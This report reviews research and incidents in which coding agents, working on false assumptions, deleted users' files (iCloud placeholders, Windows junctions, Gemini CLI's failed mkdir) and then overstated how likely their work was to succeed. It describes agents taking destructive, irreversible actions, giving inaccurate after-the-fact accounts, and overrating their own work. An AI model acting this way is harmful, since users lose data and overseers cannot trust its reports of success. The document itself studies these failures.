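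Do and colleagues attribute much of this to the harness, since the same model behaved very differently in different ones. On the running and testing tasks, the judge flagged GPT-5's reading in 51% of runs in smolagents and 97.5% in Agno. OpenHands gives agents a file tool that combines reading with writing, even for tasks that only require reading, and the researchers trace many of the unrequested changes to this tool. They also conclude that better prompting could not resolve these failures, but their data on reading are less clear. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents, written rules, including one to inspect the relevant files, lowered the share of flagged runs from 52.2% to 39.3%, although more runs then failed the task. All four models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

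### Files read and misunderstood

An agent can open a file and still misjudge what it contains. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. It involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and iCloud, Apple's storage service. To save space, iCloud can keep the full version of a file on Apple's servers and leave only a placeholder in the usual folder on the computer. Cowork copied such placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copies lacked the files' contents, and deleting a placeholder normally deletes the full version from iCloud as well.

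The researchers rebuilt the incident offline with synthetic files. They also built a matched control, a test environment that was identical except that it lacked the hazard, in this case the placeholders. They ran two commercial products without approval prompts: Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each deleted the files in all three sessions, and neither lost any in the control. The two products did no harm in nine other rebuilt incidents, so general carelessness does not explain the result.

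Wang and colleagues point out that the placeholders passed the user's own check because they had the right checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical. When an agent copies a placeholder, the copy has the same checksum as the placeholder. Comparing the checksums tests whether the copy matches the original, but not whether the original is complete, which the plan also required.

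A list of file sizes would have been a better check, since a photo cannot have zero bytes, but it helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. The researchers had another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from all their rebuilt incidents. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte placeholders. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164 sessions, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

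Three sessions per product is a small sample, since an agent that deletes the files only half the time would still delete them in all three sessions one time in eight. But the same two models also deleted the files in 3 of 3 sessions in the researchers' own simpler harness, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The experiment cannot show that Cowork went wrong for exactly the same reason, because incident reports leave out details such as the system prompt, and the researchers filled these gaps with neutral defaults. The problem may also be temporary, since a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not delete the placeholders' originals in the same test.

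An agent can misread a tool's output in the same way. Do and colleagues gave their agents a tool that lists the files a given file imports directly. If `checkout.py` imports `cart.py`, and `cart.py` imports `rates.py`, the list for `checkout.py` contains only `cart.py`. The list is correct, but an agent that assumes it is complete will never open `rates.py`. The researchers give this as one reason why agents with the tool still missed required files.

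### Commands that work differently on another system

On Linux, a folder can contain symbolic links, which point to files or folders elsewhere. The usual command for deleting a folder, `rm -r`, removes the links inside it but not the files or folders they point to. Windows has both symbolic links and junctions, which are links to other folders on the same computer. A junction looks like an ordinary folder, and some programs treat it as one.

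In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent was making eleven repairs to software for analysing historical data on stock options. It had been told to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well, but the eleventh required a fresh test folder, so the agent had to delete the old one, which contained 614 junctions that led to the live files.

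The agent wrote a Python script for the deletion. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* ("AI got access to a computer") reports that this script had a safeguard against following symbolic links. A minimal script with such a safeguard could look like this:

```
def clear(folder):
    for entry in os.scandir(folder):
        if entry.is_symlink():
            os.unlink(entry.path)
        elif entry.is_dir():
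            clear(entry.path)
            os.rmdir(entry.path)
        else:
            os.unlink(entry.path)
```

The function goes through everything in a folder. For a symbolic link, it removes only the link. It clears each subfolder in the same way before removing it, and deletes everything else as a file. But for a junction, `is_symlink()` returns False and `is_dir()` returns True, so the function follows the junction into the live folder and deletes everything there.

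The agent had evidently considered links, but its assumption about what counts as a link was wrong for Windows. Python has had a separate test for junctions, `is_junction()`, since version 3.12.

The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, so the developer had little chance to interrupt it. Only 7,332 of them were ordinary files in the old test folder. If the agent had first run the same code to count the files without deleting them, the total would have been more than seven times that number.

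Git could not restore the files, because its data was on the same disk and the script deleted most of it. An index listing the paths of 7,221 files survived, but the stored contents and the project's history were gone. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for not having a copy on another server.

This account relies entirely on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes the deletion as alleged. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* cites TechRadar as its source, so it is not independent confirmation. The explanation is plausible because Python's functions do treat junctions this way. If the post is accurate, the agent made an honest error, since it had tried to protect linked files and told the developer about the loss without being asked.

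### A failed step taken as done

A multi-step plan assumes that each step leaves the environment in the state the next one needs. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files when Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, apparently relied on a folder that did not exist. Gupta described this in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises his report.

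He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside. It proposed to create a new folder first and then move the files there. With invented names and only three files, the plan looks like this:

```
mkdir ..\archive
move notes.txt ..\archive
move plan.txt ..\archive
move budget.txt ..\archive
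```

The first line should create a folder called `archive` next to the current one. According to Gupta, the agent's `mkdir` command failed, and the agent continued as if it had worked. The Windows command `move` puts a file into the destination if the destination is a folder. If nothing with that name exists, `move` gives the file that name instead. Each later file then replaces the one before it, according to Gupta's explanation in the AI Incident Database.

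| Command | What the agent expected | What happens if the folder is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ..\archive` | An empty folder, `archive` | No folder |
| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | `notes.txt` in the folder | `notes.txt` becomes a file named `archive` |
| `move plan.txt ..\archive` | Two files in the folder | `plan.txt` replaces that file, and the notes are lost |
| `move budget.txt ..\archive` | Three files in the folder | `budget.txt` replaces it, and the plan is lost too |

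The moves leave a single file named `archive`, which has the contents of the last file moved. The summary in *Incident 1178* likewise reports that the moves overwrote all but one file.

After the first command, the agent could have exposed the error by running `dir ..\archive`, which lists a folder's contents. The output would have been an empty listing if the folder existed and an error message if it didn't. Every file was still in its old place at that point. Even after the first `move`, the notes would still have existed under another name, because the loss began with the second `move`.

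The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the explanation suggests. In its closing message, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. The agent was guessing, and its account differs from Gupta's, in which most of the files no longer existed anywhere.

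Gupta's version also depends on how the harness issued the commands. In an interactive session, `move` prompts for confirmation before it replaces a file, but in a script it does not. If a single `move` command names several files and the destination is missing, Windows reports an error and moves nothing. The files could therefore overwrite one another only if the moves ran one at a time and without a confirmation prompt. *Incident 1178* refers to a GitHub issue with a purported record of the full session, which is the best place to check how the commands ran.

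It is also unclear why the agent missed the failure. `mkdir` normally prints an error when it cannot create a folder. The model either ignored this message or never received it. In the second case, the harness would be partly at fault. In the same Hacker News discussion, a user of several coding tools reports cases in which the model could not determine whether a command had failed, or received only part of its output. This is one person's experience, but it shows why an agent should not treat the absence of an error message as proof of success.

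The agent also wrote in its closing message that the harness did not let it search outside the project folder. If the new folder was outside too, `dir` might have failed even if `mkdir` had worked. The agent would then have had no way to confirm that the destination existed, which is a good reason not to move the only copies of a user's files there.

### Packages that do not exist

A script often begins by installing packages. In Python, `pip install` followed by a name downloads the package of that name from a public collection. A language model can combine familiar parts into a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

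*We Have a Package for You!* (2024), by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against lists of existing ones. The share that did not exist averaged at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

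Many of these invented names recur. When the researchers reran each prompt that had produced one ten times, 43% of the names came back every time. Asking the model again is therefore a poor way to check whether a package exists, because the model can repeat an invented name as consistently as a real one. Looking the name up in the package registry is quick and does not depend on the model.

These rates describe models from 2024 or earlier. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) extended the question to the programming language Rust and found that the rate of invented packages depends on the model, the language and how specific the request is. Models with better scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, tended to invent fewer packages. This suggests that newer models have improved, but neither study measured what happens when an agent can run the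 installation command and read the result.

For such an agent, an invented package name is usually the least dangerous of the false assumptions in this section, because the installation fails at once and the agent can look for the correct name, much as it can recover from the failed import of `textual.src` in the first section. An invented name is more dangerous when a package with that name exists. The package may be an unrelated project, or an outsider may have registered the name because models often invent it. The installation then succeeds, and the script runs code that neither the user nor the agent has examined. In the second case, the agent's mistake has made an attack possible. The agent would have to check who publishes the package and whether its documentation describes the functions the script will call, because checking only that the package exists would not prevent this.

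## How far stated confidence departs from success

A user who cannot check every assumption behind a script can ask the agent how likely it is to work. The answer is useful if it matches the success rate, or at least is lower for scripts that fail than for scripts that succeed. Researchers have asked models for these estimates on single functions, multi-file code changes and command-line tasks. The models usually overestimated their success by a wide margin, and their estimates were often little better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

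### Single pieces of code

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, CodeGen2 and OpenAI's early Codex model, which predates the agent of that name. The models wrote functions from descriptions, completed missing lines and repaired one-line bugs, then rated their own code in response to a second prompt. GPT-3.5 completed 33% of the missing lines correctly, and its ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42. Across all 13 combinations of model and dataset, the ECE of these ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.60.

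To show whether such ratings are worth having, the researchers compared them with the constant forecaster from the first section, which always predicts the average success rate *r*. Its Brier score is *r*(1 − *r*), and the skill score measures the improvement over it:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{r(1-r) - \text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

Stated confidence had a negative skill score in all 13 combinations. Forecasting a model's average success rate every time would have been more accurate than using its ratings.

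The usual correction is Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 40% of the time, the curve turns 90% into 40%. Spiess and colleagues fitted the curve on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. ECE, averaged over all their measures of confidence, fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but the skill score of stated confidence never rose above 0.02.

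If the ratings carry no information, the calibration curve turns all of them into the average success rate. ECE then drops to almost zero, although the numbers cannot help anyone choose between two pieces of code. The researchers call this bucket collapse. A curve can also fail on a new kind of task. One fitted to token probabilities for line completion gave an ECE of 0.54 on function writing, compared with 0.08 for a curve fitted to function writing.

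### A hundred tasks from real projects

Kaddour and colleagues studied newer models on much longer tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real software projects. On average, these tasks require changes to 107 lines in four files. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works.

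One agent wrote each patch, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read and search the project but not run code. Before the work it saw only the task and the project, and afterwards it also saw the patch. In a variant of the later review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows average estimates in percent. For the bug-finding review, and for GPT and Claude before the work, the estimates were calculated by adding the reported gap to the success rate.

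| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. The constant forecaster would again have done better than all nine sets of estimates in the table. Its Brier score would be about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the scores in the table ranged from 0.26 for Claude's bug-finding reviews to 0.77 for Gemini's estimates before the work.

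Asking three models did not help much either. Before the work began, they all predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Overconfident estimates could still be useful for ranking, so the next table gives AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
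|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks, so the intervals are wide, and most include 0.5, the value for guessing. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but chance would produce this pattern one time in eight even if seeing the patch made no difference. The data therefore suggest, but do not prove, that reading a patch makes a model worse at predicting whether the patch works. They are stronger evidence that reading the patch does not help much, which is surprising because the patch is what passes or fails.

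A task from qutebrowser, a web browser, shows how this can happen. The patch had to add a new dark-mode setting, and before the work began, the estimating agent gave it a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was that the setting needs the exact internal name used by Chromium, the underlying browser engine, and that name might not appear in the project's own files. After reading the patch, the agent raised its estimate to 82% because the code handled the different versions and its logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch shifts attention from what made the task hard to how the code looks.

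Failure on such tasks is more predictable than these figures imply. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. A small second model trained to imitate the agent reached 0.77 using only the agent's output. The output therefore contained signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence did not reflect.

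### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence gap by 13 to 15 points for each model. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, because the agent took almost twice as many steps.

In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the patch had to make a new kind of book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a one-line addition that resembled the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function builds the output without the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

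Such a case shows a reviewer learning something, but a lower average alone does not. If a reviewer subtracts 12 points from every estimate, 85% becomes 73% and 75% becomes 63%. The average moves closer to the success rate, but the patches stay in the same order. The researchers separated the two effects by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that didn't.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | *p*-value of the difference |
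|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful and failed patches, so searching for bugs made the model more pessimistic but no better at spotting bad patches. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches, as they should, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

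Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, which lowered ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews. They conclude that for GPT the new instruction adds nothing that recalibration could not. That conclusion holds up, but 0.01 may understate the error on new tasks, because the paper does not describe fitting the curve on some tasks and testing it on others, as Spiess and colleagues did. Even a forecaster who knew the true success rate would typically miss the observed rate on 100 new tasks by about 0.04.

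Recalibration probably moves nearly every estimate close to 35%, which is a bigger problem than the missing test. GPT's ordinary reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, only slightly better than chance, so the best recalibration curve is probably almost flat. A Brier or skill score for the rescaled estimates would show this, but the paper gives neither. A user can learn from the rescaled estimates that about a third of the patches will work, but can't use them to choose better which patches to accept, because recalibration keeps the estimates in the same order.

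In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each estimated the chance that their own and each other's patches would succeed, and the estimates were too high on average in all four pairings. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so GPT's apparent bias toward its own patches may be partly a correct judgment of quality.

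The answer format can also affect how much confidence a model states. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to pick a number from a scale, but in only 14% when it answered in words. The coding studies in this section all had models state their confidence as a number, so some of the overconfidence they measured may come from that format, though none of them compared the two formats.

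### Accepting work when failure costs money

An inflated estimate does harm when someone acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models use their estimates to decide which tasks to take on. In the first experiment, which involved no such decisions, a model estimated its chance of solving each of the 1,140 short Python problems in the benchmark BigCodeBench and tried to solve the problem in a separate session. The prompt for the estimate warned that a later failure would be very costly.

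All the models tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their success. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, because a model that reasons first can solve a short problem while reasoning and then rate the finished solution.

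In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row. It could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. After each accepted contract it received the result, and everything stayed in its prompt. The tasks came from two groups, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting every contract therefore led to an average profit of zero, as did declining every contract, while a model that judged each task correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

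Accepting a contract with probability of success *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected earnings are 60 cents, so accepting is sensible. But if its real chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average.

The models' decisions fitted this pattern. Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts and found that nearly all decisions followed it. The threshold also indicates how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold *p*ₜ, a model with *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility *u*, the value it places on an amount of money, satisfies

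$$p_t\,u(w+1) + (1-p_t)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If a model with no money accepts only contracts to which it gives more than a 70% chance of success, then setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were almost rational given their estimates, but still poor because the estimates were too high.

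Two details of the prompt weaken this evidence. The model gave its estimate and then its decision in a single line, so it may have written a decision to match the number. The prompt also told the model to decline any contract it was not confident about, which could account for much of its caution. The experiment shows that stated confidence and decisions agree when a model produces them together, but it is weaker evidence that an agent acts on a confidence estimate in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for one.

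Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It had not become better at ranking the tasks, but a model that ranks them better than chance makes some profit once it declines those it ranks lowest. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at almost the same rate and made roughly zero profit. Even at the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success on more than half of the tasks, although only half of the earlier ones had been solvable.

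### Estimates during the work

An agent working on a long task has many chances to notice trouble and stop, so Kaddour and colleagues had the estimating agent read the unfinished trajectory a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The table gives the average estimates in percent.

| Model | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
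| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Confidence fell during both successful and failed runs, and at each stage the average estimates for the two groups were within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Halfway through, Claude's ECE was a fairly good 0.19, but only because its average estimate was falling past the true success rate. By three quarters of the way through, Claude was underestimating its success rate by 10 points, an exception to the paper's statement that all its results show overconfidence.

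The average estimate rose again when the estimating agent saw a finished patch, from 17% to 61% for Claude. This is possibly because a patch contains only the final code, without the failed attempts and open questions that appear in an unfinished trajectory.

In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The experiment tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, of which 499 ran. Each model had up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after every call. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success. Then their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too, and the ranking became worse than at the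 start. Models with a reasoning mode did no better than the rest.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the opposite trends. In Barkan's experiment, the agent rated its own work partway through. In Kaddour's, a separate agent read the trajectory, with instructions to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found confidence above the success rate with all three methods it tested, suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. This tendency would raise an agent's ratings of its own work but not an outside reader's ratings.

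The two studies also measured progress differently. Kaddour's checkpoints always fall before the end of the run. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls, and when an agent submitted its solution early, they carried its last estimate forward to all the remaining steps. Their later averages therefore include many runs in which the agent already considered the job finished, and in Kaddour's data, estimates are much higher for finished work. The models and tasks differed as well.

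No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) casts some doubt on the first explanation. Like Barkan and colleagues, it collected confidence from the working agent alongside each tool call, but average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, so an agent that rates itself does not always grow more confident. Even the final figure was well above the 31% success rate. For Claude models, both experiments found that late estimates ranked tasks by likelihood of success less accurately than early ones, so a change in confidence is a poor signal for stopping a run.

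### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

All these success rates depend on tests, which can reject correct patches. The reviewer in Kaddour's study estimated whether the patch was correct, so each wrongly rejected patch adds to its apparent overconfidence. This problem is serious because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Codex-based agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken.

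The true success rate is at most the measured rate plus the share of broken tasks. It would reach that limit if the tests had rejected a correct patch on every broken task. A less extreme assumption is that a model solves broken tasks as often as sound ones but gets no credit for them. GPT's 35 successes would then have come from about 70 sound tasks, making its true rate about 50%. All figures in the table are percentages.

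| Model | Claimed | Measured | Equal success on broken tasks | Upper limit, 30% broken | Upper limit, 34.1% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 61 |

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the upper limit on each model's success rate is below its stated confidence, though only by four points for Claude. If the engineers' figure is used instead, Claude's limit reaches its stated confidence. The share of broken tasks in Kaddour's sample is also uncertain. If 30% of the whole set is broken, a random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain from 22 to 38 broken ones, and with 38, GPT's limit would also reach its stated confidence. Closing Gemini's gap would require 55 broken tasks, which is far outside that range.

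These limits assume that a model solved every broken task while failing half or more of the sound ones, which is hard to believe. They also assume that every fault caused correct patches to be rejected. Some tests instead check too little and let incomplete patches pass, which makes the measured success rate too high. According to OpenAI, this was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks in the agents' check and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Leaving these tasks out of the engineers' figure lowers the limits to about 60, 47 and 52%, clearly below the claims.

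An independent audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but the tests provided an address every time. Another task's tests required a comparison to return the wrong result. The audit relied heavily on Claude's analysis of the tests, so its count is less certain than the individual examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, which also makes success look higher than it should.

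Faulty tests are a greater threat to the findings about ranking. If some recorded failures are really correct patches, even a reviewer with perfect judgment cannot rank every recorded success above every recorded failure. In the extreme case for GPT, 30 of its 65 recorded failures would be correct. If these patches received the same range of estimates as the recorded successes, a perfect reviewer would get an AUROC of only 0.77, and the measured 0.58 would correspond to a true value of about 0.65. GPT's reviews may be somewhat more informative than they appear.

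Barkan's third experiment has a different weakness, because it used SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A model that remembers a solution succeeds more often than its ability warrants, which would tend to shrink the gap between confidence and success. But remembering the solution might also make the model more confident, so the net effect is unclear. The first two experiments found the same overconfidence on BigCodeBench, which neither of OpenAI's audits covered.

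### Models from 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small models that can run on a personal computer. The tasks were command-line jobs such as configuring systems and repairing projects, with 100 from the TBLite benchmark and 89 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and its actual success rate was measured over up to 32 attempts per task.

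| Model | Success, TBLite | Gap, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

One task required a server that checks access tokens. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

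The gap between GLM-5.2's stated confidence and its success rate is much smaller than the gaps in Kaddour's study, but GLM-5.2 also succeeded more often, which left less room for overestimation. On TBLite, its confidence implied a failure rate of about 14%, roughly half the actual rate of 27%. Claude Opus 4.5's implied failure rate was also about half the actual rate, at 39% against 73%. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 is no better than the 0.20 it would get by always predicting its average success rate. Much of the apparent improvement in calibration could therefore come from higher success rates.

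There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.19 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, about half of what Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex on a different benchmark. The error was 0.14 with an adapted harness, but the difference could be due to chance. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering, where GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the same test.

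*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared agents' ratings of their own work with the percentage of hidden tests they passed. The agents rebuilt a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, then rated their success from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. In a later round with a differently worded question, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to a program that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

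This does not show that Opus 5 is underconfident. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. It was also asked only how well it had done in that round, with no mention of tests, so its score of 86 need not be a prediction that 86% of them would pass. Opus 5 did overrate itself when a task went badly. On the source code of the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone poorly but still gave themselves about 70, while their programs passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests. The self-scores do not cover the newer GPT-6 Astra, which the study's other experiments include.

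## How training shapes an agent's confidence

Developers train the model behind a coding agent in two stages, and either could contribute to the overconfidence measured by Kaddour et al. and others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant. They train it to imitate example answers, adjust it toward answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

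### Likely text and true text

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 scripts that reset a Django test database. In 900 of them, `./manage.py flush` follows directly after the `cd` line, and the other 100 first print the server's name. The model does best if it gives the version without the check a probability of 90%. That number is accurate for the scripts but provides no information about the database on the user's machine. The people who wrote the 900 scripts may have known which server they were on, or checked it in another window, and their scripts do not record that.

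Even flawless training text would not prevent errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They imagine a quiz that mixes valid statements and errors half and half. A statement counts as valid if the base model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The model's errors in this quiz set a lower limit on the errors in its own text:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

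|*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. If errors also far outnumber valid statements, a model that misclassifies 10% of the quiz makes errors in at least about 20% of its output.

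The limit is strictest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The address of a company's live server is equally arbitrary and usually does not appear in the training text at all. The theorem limits only what a model can know from memory, however, so an agent can still find the address by looking it up.

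The theory also fits commands less well than birthdays. In an earlier version by two of its creators, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, so a common command is never an error. The 2025 version allows any division of responses into valid and erroneous, but the division may depend only on the prompt and the response, which Kalai and colleagues list as a limitation. Whether `flush` is a mistake depends on the server, which the prompt may not mention.

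### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's confidence before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match significantly worse. The result comes from one old model, and the probabilities of four answer letters are different from a stated confidence in a finished script.

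Later work suggests that the damage depends on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version whose only post-training was imitating example answers were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The paper attributes this to the loss used in both prediction and imitation, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. DPO's loss does not have this property. The paper also found that asking a model to reason step by step can break its calibration. Size mattered little, since even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

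*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it across datasets, so post-training does not always harm calibration. The fine-tuning was mostly imitation of example answers, which makes the result compatible with the Mistral comparison.

### When attempting pays

Reinforcement learning for coding often uses a simple score. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if its work passes the tests, and 0 if the work fails or the agent stops without finishing. If the chance of success is *p*, attempting the task earns *p* points on average and stopping earns none, so attempting has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

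The result changes if failure costs *c* points. Attempting then beats stopping when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 1, as in the contracts Barkan and colleagues offered, the agent should attempt a task only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. With *c* = 9, it needs more than a 90% chance.

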